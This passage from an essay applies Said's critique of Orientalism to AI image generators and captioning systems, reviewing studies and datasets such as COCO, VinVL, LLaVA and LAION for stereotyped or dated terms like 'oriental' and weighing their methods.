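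Aijaz Ahmad, an Indian Marxist critic, made the same charge in *In Theory* (1992) and also thought that Said gave too much weight to texts and too little to economic life. Alessandrini, in *Essential Readings*, calls this one of the main criticisms from the left and responds that Said knew colonialism was political and economic, and that his innovation was to analyze the part culture played. This defense is fair, but it limits what the book can explain. White workers who campaigned against Chinese immigration worried about wages as well as about a supposedly mysterious East, and a study of Flaubert can't explain their worries about wages.

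In 2006, after Said's death, the British historian Robert Irwin published a book-length rebuttal, *For Lust of Knowing*. Irwin portrays most Orientalists as curious, devoted and rather odd scholars, some of them opposed to empire, and he accuses Said of many factual errors. A defender can answer the first point by quoting Said, who praises Lane's "enormously intelligent and brilliant details" and denies that Orientalism expresses any "nefarious" imperialist plot. Honest and even affectionate scholars are the important case for Said's theory, which would be trivial if only bigots had used the category. The errors are harder to excuse, because Said claims that the tradition was uniform, and that claim depends on reading its texts correctly.

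Lewis and Irwin mostly dispute why scholars wrote as they did. The objection to "oriental" depends on what readers took from the writing, so it could hold even if both are right about motives. The charge about a single West is more serious for captions, because people everywhere write the English text on the web. For example, a Korean writer wrote the exhibition notice that described Korean art as "oriental". Said did foresee such cases, and warned formerly colonized peoples of the "dangers and temptations" of applying this way of thinking to themselves.

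### Orientalism in generated pictures

Researchers have recently looked for similar patterns in image generators, which make pictures from written requests. They measured the pictures, not captions, so their results can't show how often any system writes "oriental".

*Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (Zhao and Liu, 2025) applies Said's critique most directly. The study used three image generators to make 396 pictures of 11 subjects, such as women, festivals and cities, in each of 12 countries. Four vision-language models counted the political symbols, such as flags and government buildings, and the cultural ones, such as ethnic clothing. Two human experts checked 67 of the pictures. Pictures of the seven non-Western countries averaged 4.02 cultural symbols, compared with 2.87 for the five Western ones. They averaged fewer political symbols, 0.20 compared with 0.76, but that difference fell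 just short of statistical significance. Pictures of non-Western women had more cultural symbols than pictures of non-Western men, 3.90 compared with 2.52, while pictures of Western women and men hardly differed. Pictures of cities showed almost no gap between East and West.

Germany and France looked rather "Eastern" in Zhao and Liu's results. On their combined index, where a higher score means more political and less exotic, the United States scored 0.170, Britain 0.024, South Korea −0.484 and Germany −0.488. They conclude that Orientalism has contracted around a core of English-speaking countries. A more mundane explanation is the way the index treats flags. It counts a flag as a sign of sovereignty and a missing flag as a sign of exoticism, though a German street without a flag isn't exotic. With the published weights and averages, flags alone account for about half the gap between the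 United States and Germany.

Zhao and Liu's results on modernity and festivals also call for caution, and are less reliable than the difference they found in cultural symbols. The non-Western pictures looked less modern when they compared individual pictures, but the difference was not significant when they compared country averages. Their festival test implies 144 observations, although the design produced only 36 festival pictures, so they appear to have counted the four models' ratings of each picture separately.

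Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, offer evidence more relevant to replacing one word with another. They generated 26,400 faces with two versions of Stable Diffusion, a third of them from requests for an "Asian" man or woman. Most of their analysis concerns attractiveness, but they also noticed that the "Asian" faces all looked Chinese, Korean or Japanese. None appeared to come from South, Southeast or Central Asia or from the Middle East, so the Arabs at the center of Said's book were missing. Citing Said, they describe this as the reduction of a continent to one Western image. They judged the faces by eye and give no count. The generators may also have picked up American usage, in which "Asian" often means East Asian. Either way, using the accepted word did not make the pictures more varied.

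Timelessness is easier to measure in clothing. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, used two image generators to show people from 206 countries cooking, jogging, playing soccer, drinking coffee and working on a laptop. Traditional dress appeared in 28.4% of the 2,060 pictures, but in 70.4% of those for the Middle East and North Africa and 65.0% of those for South Asia. Some of this may be accurate, since many people in the Gulf states wear a robe on an ordinary working day, and the label recorded only whether clothing seemed traditional. But everyday dress doesn't explain why 15.9% of the soccer and jogging pictures showed people in clothes unsuited to the exercise.

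Before DALL-E 3 draws anything, OpenAI's software rewrites the request in more detail. For example, a request for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home became one for a couple "wearing traditional Saudi Arabian attire" and preparing a traditional dish. Alsudais found that the word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten requests that led to pictures with traditional dress and in 16.6% of the others. A list of outdated racial terms would not include "traditional", but here the word helps produce the kind of portrayal Said described.

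Lan and colleagues asked 36 East Asian volunteers (20 Chinese, 9 Korean and 7 Japanese) to make pictures of an attractive East Asian woman with three image generators. The volunteers were satisfied with only 43.7% of the 675 results. They complained of misused cultural symbols, sexualized figures and familiar racial stereotypes, much as Said's critique would suggest. But they also made 144 complaints about Westernization, such as heavy makeup, sharp cheekbones and high noses, compared with 64 about sexualized or overly feminine figures. Said wrote mostly about Western writers who made Easterners seem too strange, whereas many of these volunteers thought the women looked too Western. The sample was small, young and college-educated, and without a comparison group, such as French volunteers judging pictures of French women, it is hard to know how unusual the dissatisfaction was.

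### Explanation or analogy?

Zhao and Liu attribute their results to training data that reflect centuries of Orientalist pictures. They didn't examine any training data, but inferred this cause because all three generators showed the same tendency. The inference is reasonable, but other causes are possible, including the rewriting of requests that Alsudais found.

Said's account of how Orientalists cited one another partly explains such wording. Nerval used Lane's description of Egypt to describe Syria, and a captioning system may use an old travel book's wording to describe a recent photograph. Both can put earlier text ahead of what is in view. But Nerval copied Lane because of Lane's reputation. Repetition increases a text's influence on a language model, while the author's scholarly reputation ordinarily doesn't. A rug seller's description that appears on ten thousand web pages may have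 more influence than Lane. Orientalists also had professional and sometimes colonial interests, which a model doesn't have. If interests shape its captions, they are those of the companies that choose the data and sell the product.

Said's critique offers only an analogy for how a system comes to write "oriental". The system produces the word because of probabilities it learned from text. Said does help explain what was in that text. If the training data contain many old novels and travel books that pair "oriental" with "mysterious", his history explains the pairing, and the model may reproduce it.

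Researchers could test whether captioning systems have learned the associations that Said described along with the word "oriental". They could collect captions that call a person "oriental", match them with captions of similar pictures that use "Asian", and count words such as "exotic", "ancient" and "mysterious" in each set. If those words are more common in the "oriental" captions, the systems have learned some of those associations. If they aren't, the systems may have learned "oriental" as little more than an old-fashioned synonym, and the case against it would have to rest on how people feel about being called "oriental" today.

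## Do systems that describe pictures write such words?

Some of these systems have used "oriental." Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, showed pictures of people to six vision-language models and published lists of the words that each model favored for each social group. "Oriental" is on at least one list for Asian people from each of the five models with public weights, but on none from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The lists don't show how often a model wrote the word. Three other studies of offensive captions don't show this either, because they counted profanity, demeaning words or broad types of harm.

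The systems in these four studies date from 2017 to 2024, and the results may not hold for newer models.

### Early captioning models

The paid workers who captioned COCO had no instructions about race. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) searched the training captions for racial descriptors and checked by hand the matches for words like "white" and "black", which can also describe a shirt. They estimated that workers used a racial descriptor 0.03% of the time for people who appeared white and 0.54% of the time for people who appeared Black, or 18 times as often. Of the captions that called someone white, 26.9% also mentioned a person of another race. Workers apparently treated whiteness as the default and mentioned it partly for contrast.

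These percentages are indirect estimates. Zhao and colleagues hired other workers to label the skin color of 28,315 people in COCO's validation pictures, which are separate from the training pictures. To get rates for the training captions, they had to assume that both sets show the same mix of people. They also give no rate for people who appear Asian. The workers labeled skin color from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest), and Zhao and colleagues reduced these labels to "lighter" and "darker", which can't be used to identify people of East Asian descent.

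A bigger problem for this question is that "oriental" is missing from their list of descriptors, which includes "Asian", "African", "Hispanic", "Indigenous" and a few more. If a worker wrote "an oriental woman selling oranges", the search would have counted the caption as not mentioning race.

To find offensive language, Zhao and colleagues searched the training captions for words from a ready-made list of profanities. They found 1,691 matches, in about 0.40% of the captions. The matches included racial slurs and homophobic and sexist language, but they did not report how many were racial slurs.

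They then trained six captioning models on COCO, all based on designs from 2017 to 2020. Five of the models never used a racial descriptor. The other, which the paper calls Transformer, used one in 2 captions and a cultural descriptor, such as "Mexican", in 12. For 10 of these 14 pictures, no human caption contained any such word. At least some of the model's additions were wrong. For example, it described people watching a horse and carriage go by as "a group of indians". The rarity of racial descriptors in the training captions doesn't fully explain why the other models never used them, since at least one of those models used other words that were about as rare.

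Zhao and colleagues are not quite consistent about offensive words. They write in their introduction that slurs "do not yet appear to be learned", but report in their results that three of the models (Transformer, AoANet and Oscar) produced offensive language. Both statements could be true if the three models wrote swear words but no slurs. The paper includes neither the words nor a count, so it is impossible to tell. Zhao and colleagues also write in the introduction that the newer models in general have learned racial descriptors, although only Transformer wrote any.

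A model can also describe groups differently without using racial words. Zhao and colleagues selected 876 pictures in which lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people appeared in similar scenes. They trained a simple classifier to guess the group from the common words in a caption, leaving out racial descriptors. Given one caption from each group, the classifier could tell them apart about 62% of the time for captions written by people and 68% for captions written by AoANet, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the distinguishing words were harmless, such as "road" in one group's captions and "street" in the other's.

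### Demeaning words in VinVL's captions

Wang and colleagues tested VinVL, a 2021 captioning system that led the COCO rankings at the time. They used it to caption 17,360 pictures from COCO and 14,560 from Conceptual Captions, then searched the captions for demeaning words.

Many insults, such as "pig", are also ordinary words. Wang and colleagues therefore counted in three ways, using WordNet, a database that gives each sense of an English word its own entry. Their lower bound includes a word only if all its senses are on a list of demeaning ones. Their main estimate includes it if its most common sense is on the list, and their upper bound includes it if any sense is.

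| Captions | Lower bound | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL, COCO pictures | 0 | 0 | 977 |
| VinVL, Conceptual Captions pictures | 7 | 28 | 613 |
| Human, COCO | 13 | 58 | 2,492 |
| Human, Conceptual Captions | 11 | 37 | 662 |

The paper attributes the last row to COCO as well, evidently by mistake. For VinVL on Conceptual Captions, the estimate is one demeaning caption in 520, and the upper bound is one in 24. That range is so wide that the method is better for finding captions for a person to read than for measuring how often demeaning ones occur.

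Wang and colleagues conclude that VinVL used fewer demeaning words than people did. On Conceptual Captions the difference is small, 28 for VinVL and 37 for people. On COCO it looks larger, but people wrote five captions for each picture and VinVL wrote one. If the human figures count individual captions, as the wording suggests, a fair comparison divides them by five. The conclusion then still holds for the main estimate, where the human figure falls to about 12 and VinVL's is zero, but not for the upper bound, where the human figure falls to about 500 and VinVL's is 977.

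They think VinVL's numbers are low because captioning systems of this type write less varied sentences than people do. A system that describes hundreds of pictures as "a person playing tennis" rarely uses unusual words, including offensive ones. They found the same pattern with "female" as a noun for a woman, which they also consider demeaning. People had used it in 33 of the COCO captions and 9 of the Conceptual Captions, while VinVL used it in 0 and 2. If they are right, VinVL used few offensive terms because its captions were bland, and a system that writes longer and more colorful descriptions could use more.

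This method probably would not have caught "an oriental woman" in its main estimate. For adjectives, Wang and colleagues used a list of judgmental words about people. The researchers who compiled that list put words for ethnicity in a separate category, where "oriental" most likely belongs. For nouns, Wang and colleagues used the WordNet senses that other researchers had marked as offensive. If those include "Oriental" as a noun for a person, the upper bound could have included the adjective, since that bound counts a word in any sense. The phrase would then be among the 613 or the 977, along with every innocent use of a word that has a rude meaning.

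The word might also have turned up in their test for stereotypes, which did use the ethnicity category. They reasoned that a picture can't show a person's ethnicity, so the system must have guessed it. But that test flagged 65% of VinVL's captions for COCO and 79% of those for Conceptual Captions, mostly for other reasons, such as mentioning an object that wasn't in the picture. It also didn't distinguish "oriental" from "Asian".

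### "Oriental" in the answers of vision-language models

A system may describe two people differently because one is in an office and the other at a market. To rule this out, Howard and colleagues used about 171,000 pictures that the image generator Stable Diffusion made in matched sets. One set might show an accountant 12 times, as a man and as a woman from each of six groups: White, Black, Indian, Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. The pose and background stay nearly the same. Other sets combine race with being young, old, thin, obese or tattooed.

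They showed these pictures to five fairly small models with public weights (LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, BakLLaVA, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-Gemma) and collected more than 57 million responses. The word lists draw on the 12.8 million responses to five requests: describe the image in detail, invent a backstory, pretend to be the person, give five keywords for the person's characteristics, and give five keywords for the person's personality. The software picked words partly at random, so unlikely words could appear.

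The table shows which of the published lists for Asian people contain "oriental".

| Asian people shown as | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | BakLLaVA | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Women | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Young | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Old | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thin | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Obese | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
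| Tattooed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

That is 22 of 35 lists. "Asiatic", which is even more dated, is on lists from four of the five models. LLaVA-Gemma's list for Middle Eastern women also includes "oriental", which matches the older, wider use of the word that Said wrote about.

The words listed with "oriental" are often stereotypes. BakLLaVA's list for young Asians also includes "geisha", "quiet" and "studious", and its list for Asian women includes "submissive" and "obedient". Howard and colleagues connect some of these words with the idea of Asian Americans as a model minority. But each list pools thousands of responses, so it doesn't show whether "oriental" and "submissive" ever appeared in the same response.

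### How a word gets on the list

Howard and colleagues ranked words with pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how strongly a word goes with a particular body of text. They took a word's PMI with the text about one group and subtracted its PMI with the text about all the other groups. The difference simplifies to

s(w) = log₂ [ (f_D / N_D) ÷ (f_O / N_O) ]

Here f_D is the number of times the word w occurs in the text about group D, and N_D is the total number of words in that text. f_O and N_O are the same counts for all the other groups combined. A score of 0 means that the model used the word at the same rate for group D as for the other groups, a score of 1 means it used the word at twice the rate for group D, and each further point doubles the ratio. Howard and colleagues kept words that scored at least 1 and occurred at least ten times in the text about the group.

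Suppose a model writes "oriental" 20 times per million words about young Asians and once per million words about everyone else. The score is log₂ 20, or about 4.3, and the word goes on the list. If the model also writes "person" 10,000 times per million words about young Asians and 9,000 times about everyone else, "person" scores only 0.15 and stays off the list, although the model used it 500 times as often as "oriental" when describing young Asians. The score measures how much more often a word is used about one group than about others, not how common the word is.

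A word's rank on a list can also mislead because each group of Asians is compared partly with other Asians. The 29 comparison groups for young Asians include old, thin, obese and tattooed Asians. If a model used "oriental" equally often for all five Asian groups and for nobody else, the word would score only about 2.9 for each, because it would be just as common in four of the 29 comparison groups. A word that a model used only for young Asians could score far higher with far fewer uses.

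The ten-use minimum gives a rough lower bound on how often the models used "oriental". The collection has 836 pictures of young Asians, and each model gave three responses to each of five requests per picture, for a total of 12,540 responses. The three models that have "oriental" on this list therefore used it at least once per 1,254 responses on average. For Asian men, with 7,936 pictures, the minimum is one use per 11,904 responses. The true rates could be many times higher.

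The lists also don't show whether "oriental" described a person or something else, such as a robe or a pattern on the wall. LLaVA-Gemma's list for Asian men also has "oriental-style", which sounds more like clothing or decoration. The matched sets hold the background roughly constant, but Stable Diffusion may have changed clothes along with faces, so some mentions of a kimono may be accurate. Howard and colleagues repeated their toxicity test on 4,934 real photographs and got similar results, but they report no word lists for those photographs. Each list also combines the answers to all five requests, so some uses may come from invented life stories rather than anything like a caption.

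Howard and colleagues have published the responses, so other researchers could search them for "oriental", keep only the answers to the request for a plain description, and check whether each match refers to a person. This would show how often five models from 2023 and 2024 used the word for people in plain descriptions.

### What GPT-4o's lists show

For young Asians, the list from GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) is "calligraphy, tea, samurai, kendo, martial". "Oriental" isn't on this or any of the model's other lists. This is weak evidence of progress, because the test was much smaller than the one for the open models. To save money, Howard and colleagues gave GPT-4o about 26,000 of the pictures, 280 of them showing young Asians, and lowered the minimum for listing a word from ten uses to three. At one use per 1,254 responses, the lowest rate that would have put "oriental" on an open model's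 list, GPT-4o would have written the word about three times in its 4,200 responses about young Asians. It would have fallen short of three uses by chance roughly one time in three.

A word can also be missing because of how Howard and colleagues shortened the lists. They asked GPT-4 to pick out words that referred to stereotypes or might offend, and deleted the rest. Three people who checked 300 words agreed with 82% of GPT-4's picks, but GPT-4 had picked only 29% of the words they considered stereotypical or offensive, so the deleted words could easily include dated ones. Howard and colleagues add that the filter may overlook the same words that GPT-4o was trained to avoid.

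This worry seems smaller for "oriental". GPT-4 kept the word on 22 of the other models' lists for Asian people, so it evidently treated it as a problem at least much of the time. The word is also absent from all seven of GPT-4o's lists for Asian people, which is less likely to be chance than its absence from one. GPT-4o probably wrote "oriental" less often than BakLLaVA or LLaVA-Gemma, though the lists can't show that it never did.

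Tests of newer models can also miss rare words. A model that writes "oriental" in one caption out of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of never using it in a test of 1,000 captions. If the model then writes a million captions for similar pictures, about 100 of them will contain the word.

### Photographs from human zoos

Systems might be more likely to use outdated racial terms when they describe old photographs, especially those taken to portray their subjects as inferior. Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025), in *‘We can see a savage’*, tested this with pictures of human zoos, which were popular in Europe and the United States from the 1870s to the 1930s. In July 2024 they gave 100 of these pictures to version 6 of Midjourney, an image generator that can also describe pictures, and collected 20 captions for each.

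The captions contained much stronger language than anything VinVL wrote. Midjourney described people from Dahomey, in what is now Benin, as "African savages", and Kawesqar people from Chile as "barbarians" and "cavemen". Some captions called people monkeys or apes. One caption mentioned racial harmony in describing a 1958 photograph from Brussels of a white crowd feeding a Congolese girl behind a fence.

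Alenichev and colleagues sorted the 2,000 captions by type of harm, and a caption could have more than one.

| Type of harm | Captions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure, such as naming the wrong people or calling traditional dress rags | 1,090 | 54.5% |
| Essentialism, such as "tribal" or "traditional" | 832 | 41.6% |
| Othering, such as "exotic" or "primitive" | 568 | 28.4% |
| Infantilization, such as calling adults children | 535 | 26.8% |
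| Dehumanization, such as calling people animals or objects | 221 | 11.1% |

At least three types occurred together in 202 captions. These figures depend on broad definitions. The paper's examples of essentialism include "African" and "king", and saying that people smile can count as infantilization. One team member did all the coding, and the paper gives no measure of how far a second reader would have agreed. The 41.6% of captions coded as essentialism therefore wouldn't necessarily offend most readers.

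The study lists "oriental" as an example of othering, under the heading of Orientalist narratives, so Midjourney wrote the word at least once. The paper gives no count for it. The other examples under that heading are "islamic designs", "ornate" and "intricate", which suggests that "oriental" may have described patterns or clothes. Only 23 of the 100 pictures showed people from Asia, including India and Sri Lanka, while 60 showed people from Africa, so Midjourney had relatively few occasions to use the word.

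Alenichev and colleagues argue that the software "largely amplified" the colonial view of the people on display. Their examples show that it repeated that view, sometimes in nearly the same words as the original publicity. They did not show amplification, which would have required coding the original captions in the same way and comparing the totals.

The study also has no comparison photographs. If Midjourney wrote "primitive" about a picture from 1904, the cause might have been the people, the staged huts and spears, or the look of an old photograph. Pictures of European circus performers from the same years and recent pictures of people from the communities in the original photographs would help separate these causes.

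The choice of pictures made harmful captions more likely. Alenichev and colleagues deliberately chose images that are common online, because they were probably in Midjourney's training data, perhaps with their original captions. Seventeen of the pictures also had legible text printed on them, which the software tried to read. When it wrote "savages" about people from Gabon whom showmen had exhibited in Buffalo in 1901, it may have taken the word from the picture itself. The results are best read as a worst case and don't indicate what Midjourney would write about an ordinary photograph of a family in Gabon.

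Alenichev and colleagues started with 134 pictures, but Midjourney's moderation blocked 34 of them from being described. Nobody knows what the captions for those would have said, so the percentages apply only to the other 100. The moderation still allowed captions that called people savages.

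## How do such words get into the captions that systems learn from?

People wrote most of the captions in COCO and LAION, but few were writing for a machine, since paid workers wanted to finish a task and online shops wanted to sell things. "Oriental" can enter a corpus through captions from either group, old titles, Spanish place names, or captions written by models that had already learned the word. The evidence is much stronger for some of these routes than for others.

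### Paid annotators

Flickr30K contains more than 30,000 photographs, each with five captions by online workers, and developers commonly use it to train captioning models. Its creators assumed that workers who knew nothing about a picture's context would describe only what the picture showed. Van Miltenburg (2016) disputed this in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, partly by examining captions for photographs of babies.

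A search for phrases such as "Asian baby", "black baby" and "white baby" found 12 relevant pictures. Workers mentioned race in 9 of the 15 captions for the three Asian babies, 8 of the 20 for the four Black babies and 5 of the 25 for the five white babies. The search could only find pictures with at least one caption that mentioned race, so the figure for white babies, one caption per picture, is the lowest possible. van Miltenburg therefore sorted all 697 pictures with "baby" in a caption. Workers had mentioned race for fewer than 1% of the 504 white babies, about 5% of the 66 Asian babies and about 11% of the 36 Black babies, though the Asian and Black figures rest on only seven pictures.

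Some captions for the Asian babies gave the mother's race instead. For two of the three pictures, van Miltenburg lists the wording as "Asian/oriental woman", so at least one worker for each picture evidently wrote "oriental". Van Miltenburg was studying how often workers mention race and doesn't discuss the word.

The background of an ordinary photograph may prompt workers to mention where someone comes from. Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019), in *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, avoided this by using 597 portraits in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt against a white background. Workers in India and the United States described each portrait with ten words or two-word phrases. The table shows how often at least one of the ten concerned race, ethnicity, nationality or religion.

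| Person in the portrait | Workers in India | Workers in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 62% | 62% |
| Asian men | 51% | 58% |
| Black men | 44% | 42% |
| Black women | 35% | 40% |
| Latina women | 29% | 39% |
| Latino men | 31% | 31% |
| White men | 29% | 39% |
| White women | 30% | 28% |

Otterbacher and colleagues conclude that workers treat white people as the default, but their figures better support the narrower claim that workers treat Asian people as the exception. Workers in the United States mentioned race almost as often for white men as for Black men, and less often for Latino men than for either. Across the two countries combined, workers still mentioned race significantly more often for Black men than for white people, but the gap was much smaller than the one for Asians. American workers also brought up race sooner for Asians, mentioning it first in 15% of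 descriptions of Asian men, compared with 5% for white men.

Annotators can use a dated word for race only when they mention race. If they mention it most often for Asian people, they have the most chances to write "oriental", even if they are no more old-fashioned about Asian people than about anyone else. Annotators also made other poor choices. For one portrait of an Asian man, the tags from India include "yellow skin" and those from the United States include "non-american", though nothing in the portrait shows his nationality.

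Earlier annotations can also affect later ones. In an experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, *Social Cues, Social Biases* (Otterbacher, 2018) found that workers' wording became more stereotyped when they saw an image's "popular tags". A worker who sees "oriental" among those tags may well repeat it.

COCO's captions may also contain "oriental", but Zhao and colleagues did not include it in the list of racial descriptors they searched for. In *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) found "Oriental" 23 times as an answer in VQA 2.0, a related collection. Workers wrote its questions about COCO's photographs, and ten other workers answered each question. One of the 23 answers was to a question about a woman's nationality.

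The portion they studied has about 658,000 questions, with about 6.6 million answers. If the 23 are individual workers' answers, that is about one in 290,000. But most of the questions aren't about anyone's ancestry, so the word was more common than this among answers where it could have come up. Only 799 questions contain "race" or "ethnicity", and some of those are about horse races. Hirota and colleagues also don't report how many of the 23 answers described people, and some may have described objects such as rugs, for which "oriental" is an acceptable word.

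### Sellers and search terms

Alt text is optional, and many websites omit it. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, summarize research finding that even reputable, busy websites supplied it for only about half their images, and that only 0.1% of 9.2 million tweets had any. The same summary mentions sites that attached poor alt text to as many images as possible to rank higher in search results rather than to help blind readers.

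Shops have a reason to care about search results, and they wrote many of the captions in LAION. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) analyzed the text of LAION-2B-en, the English portion of LAION-5B, and found that about 6% of it, or roughly 140 million captions, came from the image server of Shopify, which hosts online shops. Pinterest, Amazon and eBay were also among the largest sources.

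In a hypothetical example, a shop might add "oriental" to the description of a silk robe because some customers still search for that word. If an Asian woman wears the robe in the photo, the training data ends up with a picture of her captioned something like "oriental silk robe women". From this image and caption alone, a system can't tell whether the word refers to the robe or the woman. A word that most people accept for goods could therefore become attached to people, even though no one used it to describe a person.

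According to Elazar and colleagues, more than half of the texts in LAION-2B-en, about 1.25 billion, have at least one exact duplicate, and the most common text, "Front Cover", occurs a million times. One popular product description could therefore put "oriental" in the corpus thousands of times. Stock-photo sellers also have an incentive to use keywords that buyers search for. But it isn't known how often shops or stock-photo sites use "oriental" for people.

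There is more evidence about pornography, where ethnic labels often serve as search terms. When Birhane and colleagues typed "Asian" into a public search page for LAION-400M, an earlier corpus of about 414 million pairs, it returned images that clearly came from pornographic websites. The page used CLIP to match pictures to the query, so the results could have reflected CLIP's associations as much as the corpus. The team therefore searched the captions directly for three words and counted how many matches also had a sexual or violent term in the caption or web address.

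| Word in the caption | Captions | Share with a listed term |
|---|---|---|
| "Desi" (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34.1% |
| "Latina" | 37,769 | 28.2% |
| "Nun" | 16,766 | 16.4% |

These shares may be too high. The listed terms included "hot", "sex" and "rape", and the team says it simply tested whether any of them was present. If the software also matched parts of words, it would have counted every web address containing "photo", as well as captions about grapes and Essex. It is also hard to know how unusual 34% is without a figure for ordinary captions. LAION's own software, which judged the pictures, rated 9,327 of the 11,782 "Desi" pairs with a listed term as unlikely to be unsafe. The team took this as a sign that LAION's ratings were unreliable, but it could equally mean that the list of terms was too broad. Even so, the results for "Asian" suggest that pornographic sites could also be a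 source of "oriental".

### Old titles and other languages

Museums and archives often keep a work's long-standing title even when they would not choose it today. A Rembrandt portrait from 1632 is widely known as *Man in Oriental Costume*. A web page that shows the painting will probably repeat the title in its alt text, and the word then enters the corpus with a picture of a man in a turban. Curators have good reasons to keep such titles, which help people find works and record how earlier viewers saw the subjects, but a corpus that contains only the picture and the title lacks that context.

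Alenichev and colleagues thought Midjourney might have learned from photographs of human zoos together with their original captions. That would be a harsher example, but they couldn't inspect its training data to check. It is still unknown how many archive titles the LAION corpora contain, and how many of those titles use dated racial terms.

Many instances of "oriental" come from captions in other languages, where the word mostly has the harmless sense of "eastern". *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Spanish, Portuguese and Italian make up about a sixth of LAION2B-multi, the part of LAION-5B in identified languages other than English. That is well over 300 million captions. The Italian form is *orientale*, which a search for the exact English word would miss.

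Some of these captions do refer to people. Many Spanish speakers use *una mujer oriental* for an East Asian woman, and a model that translates the phrase word for word produces "an oriental woman". Foreign captions can also end up in the English portion, LAION-2B-en, because software that identifies languages makes more mistakes with short texts, and a caption may be little more than a place name. A count of "oriental" in LAION-2B-en would then include some Spanish captions about coastlines, where the word means "eastern".

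### Captions by earlier models

Models now write more captions than any team of annotators could. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used one vision-language model, InternVL3-8B, to describe every person that their software had detected clearly enough in LAION-400M, about 200 million in all. They told the model to use "plain, objective and scientific language". They chose it by having GPT-5.1 compare captions from four candidates, with instructions to penalize guesses about traits such as nationality.

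They then checked the captions for negative sentiment and for words connected with crime, which appeared in 0.1% to 0.3% of them. Neither check would find "oriental". If InternVL3-8B used the word in even one description out of 10,000, which is only an assumption, about 20,000 descriptions in the collection would contain it.

Girrbach and colleagues made their captions mainly to study the corpus, but they note that their method resembles how developers produce training captions. A documented case of "oriental" passing from one model's captions into another model's training data would be stronger evidence, but some models are known to write the word. The lists from Howard and colleagues imply a minimum rate for three models. At that rate, a model that captioned a million pictures of young Asians would write about 800 captions containing "oriental".

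### The audits of LAION

Birhane and colleagues returned to LAION in 2023 to find out whether hateful text becomes more common as a corpus grows. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, which is more than five times as large. They took 100,000 captions from each of the 160 files that make up the two corpora, for a total of 3.2 million captions from the smaller corpus and 12.8 million from the larger one.

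They ran every caption through pysentimiento, a free language-analysis toolkit with a hate classifier trained to detect misogyny and racism. The classifier gives a text three scores between 0 and 1, for being hateful, for being aimed at particular people and for being aggressive. The Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold t:

HCR(t) = 100 × (number of sampled captions with a score above t) ÷ (number of sampled captions)

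The team calculated this rate for each of a caption's three scores and for the highest of the three. Their main results use the highest score and a threshold of 0.5.

| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Captions sampled | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| Hate Content Rate | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.292% to 0.304% | 0.341% to 0.347% |

The rate rose from 298 captions per 100,000 in the smaller corpus to 344 in the larger one, an increase of about 15%. Birhane and colleagues describe the increase as nearly 12% because they cautiously compared the top of the interval for the smaller corpus with the bottom of the interval for the larger one. They also give the same two rates as averages for the hateful score alone, which is a little odd, because a count based on any of three scores should normally be higher than a count based on one.

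The difference is too large to be sampling error. LAION-2B-en would contain about 8 million such captions, at least 800,000 more than a developer would have expected from applying the LAION-400M rate to the larger corpus.

It is less certain whether size caused the increase. LAION's developers also lowered the minimum score for the CLIP filter, which keeps a pair only if picture and text match closely enough, from 0.3 for LAION-400M to 0.28 for LAION-2B-en. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible cause, and also suggest that the larger corpus may have drawn on worse parts of the web. LAION published the CLIP score of each pair, so a researcher could recalculate the rate for LAION-2B-en using only pairs that score at least 0.3. If the rate fell to 0.298%, the looser filter would explain the increase. Girrbach and colleagues cite later research on models trained on these corpora as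 a sign that a corpus's contents matter more than its size.

Some of the classifier's judgments are also debatable. An earlier version of the audit, *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), includes a few captions with their scores. A request that anyone who knows a certain man tell him to "BURN these pants" scores 0.517 for aggression, enough to count toward the Hate Content Rate. A slogan on a personalized T-shirt also counts, with a score of 0.559 for being aimed at particular people. The classifier does find some vile material, including two captions that describe sexual violence against women and score above 0.9 for hate. The rate combines racism with misogyny and other kinds of hostility, so it doesn't show how much of the total is racist.

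The 2023 audit also tested whether removing unsafe pictures removes hateful text. LAION supplied a score for how likely each picture was to be unsafe, based on the picture alone, and recommended excluding pictures that scored 0.5 or more. In the LAION-2B-en sample, 6.25% of the captions on excluded pictures were probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the rest. But the filter excluded so few pictures that, if 0.344% of all captions were hateful, roughly two thirds of the hateful captions stayed in. Some of these were extremely violent toward women but accompanied inoffensive pictures, which a filter based only on pictures is not designed to remove.

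LAION took its corpora offline in December 2023 because of the suspected abuse material that later led to Re-LAION-5B, not because of the language in the captions. Researchers still use the older corpora. Girrbach and colleagues worked from a September 2022 copy of LAION-400M that still had about 91% of the original pairs, and they describe the corpus as popular in academic research.

### Counting the word itself

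A hate classifier is designed to detect hostility, and "portrait of an oriental girl" expresses none. The classifier might still react to the word if it was trained on hateful posts that contained it, but the audit doesn't test this. The Hate Content Rate may therefore not track how many captions call people "oriental". It could fall to zero while millions of captions still used the word.

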